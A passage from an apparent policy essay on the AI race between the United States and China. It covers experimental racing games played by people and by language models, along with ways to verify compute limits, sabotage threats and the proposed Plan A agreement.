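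In other laboratory games in which choices change a stock or state, people sometimes use past play to support cooperation, but not reliably. In *Dynamic Incentives and Markov Perfection*, most players cooperated this way when each player's choices strongly affected the other, both immediately and through the future state. When either effect was missing, more players used Markov strategies, which depend only on the current state. Vespa (2020), in *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game*, found that people sharing a resource had trouble cooperating even when they had much to gain. Their behaviour most often fitted Markov strategies, though these became less common as the gains from cooperation grew. In *An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game*, pairs who harvested a resource in continuous time settled at several different levels,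 and those who followed simple rules of thumb ended up close to the best equilibrium.

### Seven language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the two-player game to seven language models, each racing against a copy of itself. Although they call these frontier models, five of the seven come from their developers' smaller and cheaper lines. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds. It also shows how much a statistical model, fitted to each group's choices, relied on three pieces of information to predict the next one. (The rest of the weight went to the player's own last move and the round number.)

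| Player | Unsafe choices | Rival's last move | Gap in progress | Maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% | 22% |
| People | 56% | 48% | 14% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% | 23% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% | 27% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 13% | 40% |

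GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost exactly as often as people did, but the rival's last move was a poor predictor of the model's next move. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe much less often than people did, but its choices followed the rival's last move about as closely as people's did.

The 43% for Claude Opus 5 is misleading because the rival's last move only reflected the risk level. The model and its copy both chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. This is also the most profitable pattern for a pair, since two players earn more when both choose Unsafe at a risk of 0.1 and both choose Safe at 0.9. But it is far easier to coordinate with a copy of oneself than to trust a stranger.

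People varied much more in how they played than any single model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns, and people used all eleven. GPT-5-nano kept to three mostly safe patterns in 95% of its games. Claude Opus 5 always followed one of two patterns that began with both players choosing Safe. A researcher who used one of these models in place of human negotiators would therefore miss most of the ways people play, even if the averages matched.

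The models' choices also depended heavily on the instructions. Pham and colleagues varied the description of the company's executive for five of the seven models. Replacing the most cautious of the six descriptions with the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the seven, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

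With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players, although one might expect that from the evolutionary model. But Pham and colleagues tested larger groups with only these two models, and the payoffs and instruction length changed with the number of players.

Of the two models, only GPT-5-nano's choices varied with its position in the race. Without any description of the executive, it chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. With a risk-seeking executive, the pattern reversed to 63% when leading and 50% when last, perhaps because the copies that chose Unsafe most often had become the leaders. GPT-5.4-nano, without a description, chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in every position.

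### From nine rounds to several years

The participants played for a £2 prize on top of a fixed £2 fee, and a setback cost them only what they had earned in the race. A government that feared losing control of an AI system, or losing a war, might be far more careful than they were or far more determined to win, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

The structure of the game, more than the size of the stakes, makes it hard to apply the results to safety agreements. Players saw every choice as soon as the round ended, so nobody had time to build a secret lead. They could not talk or sign anything, so they had no agreement to break. Since a setback hit only the winner, the experiment didn't test the shared danger that makes restraint attractive to both sides in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

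Progress in the game also works differently from compute. Players keep the steps they have taken, but being ahead does not make them move faster in the next round. A country with more data centres, by contrast, can do more research and may earn more money to build others. Vespa and Wilson (2019), in *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games*, note that the rule linking present choices to future conditions can change incentives substantially, especially when players use history-dependent strategies. People's reactions to a half-step lead may therefore be weak evidence of how a government would react to a lead that grows by itself.

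The high rate of Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 0.9 is harder to dismiss, because most choices were Unsafe even though mutual safety was possible and far more profitable, and players could see what their rival was doing. Governments have diplomats, analysts and years to find the better outcome, but a treaty that only makes restraint worthwhile may not be enough to produce restraint.

Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns to the game. A new version would also have to hide each player's choices for a few rounds and let one player's setback ruin both players in order to resemble an agreement on compute.

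## Do the models' conditions hold for real compute?

In the experimental races, players saw each other's choices after every round. Governments would have to find out what a rival had built and how the rival was using it. They would also need a way to restrict compute and a punishment they would be willing to carry out.

Much of the evidence on whether they could do this comes from Plan A, a proposal for a US–China agreement that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. The two countries would declare their AI chips, let each other inspect their data centres and publish the research done there. They would also slow development so that superintelligence arrived around 2040. The AI Futures Project spent a lot of time on how each side might cheat, but most of its figures are its own estimates, and it wants governments to adopt the plan.

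### Counting the chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten ways of detecting secret training runs and data centres by how much help each needs from the suspected country. Satellites and estimates of power use don't need the country's permission, but inspections do. Chips that report their own location require rules about how companies make them.

Large data centres are hard to hide. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the plan, most AI chips are in sites the size of small cities that use as much electricity as entire power plants produce. Sales records from Nvidia, which designs chips, and TSMC, which makes them, could lead inspectors to most of the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips this way. Auditors at the few factories that make such chips could track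 new ones from production onwards. These records will matter more than satellite images if developers learn to train one model across many ordinary-looking sites.

A small remainder of compute would stay hidden. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, reports a median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. If the United States has half of the world's compute and uses half of that for research, the secret project has 2% as much research compute. By the square-root rule in *Agreements Have a Clock*, it works at 14% of the American speed. A takeoff that would take the Americans 18 months would take the secret project about 19 years, if it got no more chips and learned nothing from anyone else.

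But it would learn from others. The same author puts the risk that a secret project overtakes the parties to the agreement, or gets on track to, at around 20%. Astral Codex Ten says such an agreement would have to be "impossible to cheat", and a 20% risk is too high to meet that standard.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that if a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the declared projects could probably do it in a few months. Anyone who fears the hidden cluster, he says, should fear an open race even more. This is a good argument for wanting an agreement, but it doesn't make the agreement easier to enforce, because a hidden cluster that powerful would also be more tempting to build.

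### Seeing what the chips do

Companies use the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research, so inspectors would have to tell these uses apart. In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue by contrast that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would have few ties to the wider economy. That may be true of a separate government programme, but the leading companies now develop their most capable models as commercial products, which fits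 Vaynman and Volpe's description better.

Engineers are designing monitors that would reveal less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a tap on every wire that carries information in or out of a data centre. Each tap would record a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and have a separate, privacy-preserving facility check it. The system is meant to make it infeasible to smuggle out the results of undeclared work.

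This technology isn't ready. Astral Codex Ten expects it to take one or two years. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers have mostly agreed on a minimum version, which would not rely on either country's chips.

Verification might be cheap. Kokotajlo estimates that it would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. However, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which drafts its own treaty, concedes that verification could leak sensitive information.

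Auditors who visit once a month also leave a cheater a month to work in. Kokotajlo would rather have data centres publish their research logs as the work happens, so that rival companies and governments can watch all the time. The trouble is that a secret project can read the logs too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives rough estimates for three arrangements:

| What leaves the data centre | Progress a secret project could use | Safety-relevant information available to the public |
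|---|---|---|
| Almost all research | 38% | 90% |
| Auditors' redacted reports | 24% | 40% |
| A periodic yes-or-no signal | 7% | 0% |

The fastest way to catch cheating at declared sites is therefore also the most helpful to someone cheating elsewhere.

Better algorithms are harder to monitor than chips under any of these arrangements. Kokotajlo worries that government auditors could mistake dangerous training for harmless alignment research. If a company found a better training method during a pause and kept it secret, its rival would count the same chips as before and see no reason to respond.

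### How fast compute grows, and what governments could hold back

In Kokotajlo's example, a country is one year from superintelligence in 2029. If it agreed to stop but kept building data centres, it might be only a month away by 2033. Gan's assumptions give a similar result. If compute doubles every six months, it grows 256-fold in four years, which makes research 16 times as fast and cuts 12 months of work to about three weeks. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI is 2.2-fold growth a year, which probably understates the growth in computing power. At that rate, 12 months of work would shrink only to about two and a half months.

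Depreciation offsets this growth only slowly. In 2025, large cloud companies wrote off their servers over about five or six years, which is close to the 20% annual rate in the two-country example. At that rate, 45% of a country's compute would be left four years after it stopped buying chips. A ban on purchases would stop the growth, but for years each country would still have plenty of compute for a breakout.

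Limiting how companies use their chips would cost them less. Kokotajlo proposes that frontier companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and training. He thinks research and training now take perhaps half. He guesses that the change would slow progress by 25–50%, and Gan's square-root rule gives a slowdown of 37%. Governments could check such a split without much expertise. But a company could switch its chips back to research almost at once, which would help a country respond to a breach and would also make it easier to commit one.

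Tom Davidson has proposed banning new data centres while letting software improve. If that agreement collapsed, rivals would need time to build the missing compute. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this was a very reasonable alternative, but he prefers to restrict algorithms and let compute grow, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and more compute would let developers use safer but less efficient methods. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* adds that chips are easier to keep from a secret project than ideas are. It also calls the extra compute "dry tinder", because it could make a renewed race more dangerous than if nobody had slowed down. Plan A would address this risk by making sure that someone can destroy the new data centres.

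### Threats other than a race

The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the subject, credits these export controls with part of the democracies' lead in compute. By slowing China's research, the controls would give the United States more time to respond to a breakout. But they don't deter a breakout, because China faces them whether or not it complies with an agreement. The United States could turn them into a threat by relaxing them under an agreement and restoring them after a breach, but China would keep the chips it had already bought.

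Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a harsher threat in 2025, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps by covertly degrading its training runs or, at the extreme, attacking its data centres. They think AI powers are already in this position. Data centres do seem vulnerable. The OECD's *US AI Datacenters Face Chinese Espionage and Sabotage Risks* (2025) summarises a report that warns of sabotage at advanced American sites, including some still under construction.

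Sabotage could easily escalate. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state might consider a cyberattack or a conventional strike unlikely to provoke full-scale retaliation, and so be more willing to try one. If it was wrong, it would be at war with a nuclear power. The threat of sabotage also makes monitoring harder. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists concealment among the ways a state could protect its AI facilities. Concealing data centres would also hide them from inspectors.

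In the two-country example with shared harm, each unit of B's compute lowers A's payoff by 5. A therefore gains by destroying that compute whether or not B has broken the agreement, and only the fear of retaliation deters A. If B expects to be attacked anyway, it has little reason to comply.

Plan A would make that retaliation certain but less violent, an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction. New chips might stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. Alternatively, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. If each country moved to seize the other's data centres, the operators would presumably destroy the chips to keep them out of enemy hands, leaving both countries with roughly the compute they had before the agreement.

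Whether a government would go through with this depends on how much its economy relies on compute. Suppose each unit earns its owner b a year, in addition to the payoffs in the two-country example. If A destroys one of B's units and loses one of its own in return, A gives up a − h + b a year and is spared a + h. Its net gain is

(a + h) − (a − h + b) = 2h − b.

With h = 0.5, A would carry out the threat only if b were below 1. As AI takes over more of the economy, b rises and the threat becomes less credible, unless the breach makes A expect much more harm. Davidson and the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, raised this objection informally. Kokotajlo accepts that a government might back down if the danger was uncertain. He wants destruction to be expensive so that nobody resorts to it over tariffs.

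Smaller breaches remain a problem. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction, and that AI lacks a signal as clear as a missile launch on radar, so governments would have to rely on experts who disagree. A country that depended less on chips might also destroy everyone's chips to gain an advantage. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that exposed data centres could invite a pre-emptive attack or be destroyed during a false alarm.

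In a reply, one of the plan's authors defended the loose structure as better than the status quo and invited proposals for a better one. Kokotajlo expects ordinary pressure, such as tariffs, to deal with lesser disputes. Governments might not need anything drastic if they acted early, since in the two-country example with shared harm, an 11-week race was enough to deter a year of undetected cheating. Governments would still have to agree that a breach had happened.

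Even without cheating, the agreement might not last. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within ten years. If every such case ended the agreement, the hazard would be about 7% a year. Adding this to a 10% discount rate would cut the longest detection lag that the two-country agreement can survive from 17.9 years to 10.6 with shared harm, and from 6.9 years to 4.1 without it.

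China might also refuse to sign. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and doubts that a confident China would accept such an invasive agreement to avoid falling behind. The plan's authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

### What companies and governments promised in 2026

In February, Anthropic changed its safety policy to make pausing depend on its lead over competitors. This resembles a Markov strategy based on the gap. A competitor that held back would widen Anthropic's lead and make a pause more likely. But Anthropic itself judges the size of that lead, without seeing its rivals' unreleased models. Outsiders would struggle to tell a broken promise from a cautious estimate, and Anthropic would risk little more than its reputation by breaking its promise.

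The September pledges to embed outside evaluators in AI companies could help here, but the evaluators would only observe a company, not limit how fast it develops AI. If they found that a company was racing, they would have to be free to tell its rivals before the rivals could respond. A company might also expel its evaluators, though its rivals would probably take that as a warning.

The White House accord, also from September, relies on companies' internal controls and outside auditors. Others would learn of a breach when an auditor reported it, and there would be no legal penalty because the accord is voluntary. It also covers only American companies, so it does not reassure a government that fears China.

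American restraint could still be a useful first step. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he now wishes Plan A had begun with American regulation, followed by talks if China raced ahead. He thinks so much Chinese progress comes from copying American work that slowing the United States would also slow China, as it would in Gan's model.

The US–China dialogue on AI doesn't limit either country's compute or research. On 10 November, a week before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also said they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

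The country where an incident happened would have to report it and would presumably choose when. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert. Even so, the channel could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack or a breach, which would matter a great deal if the two countries ever agreed on limits.

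The Center for American Progress warned before the September talks that key groups might not engage with pacing until at least one of the two governments treated it as a possibility. At that month's summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.
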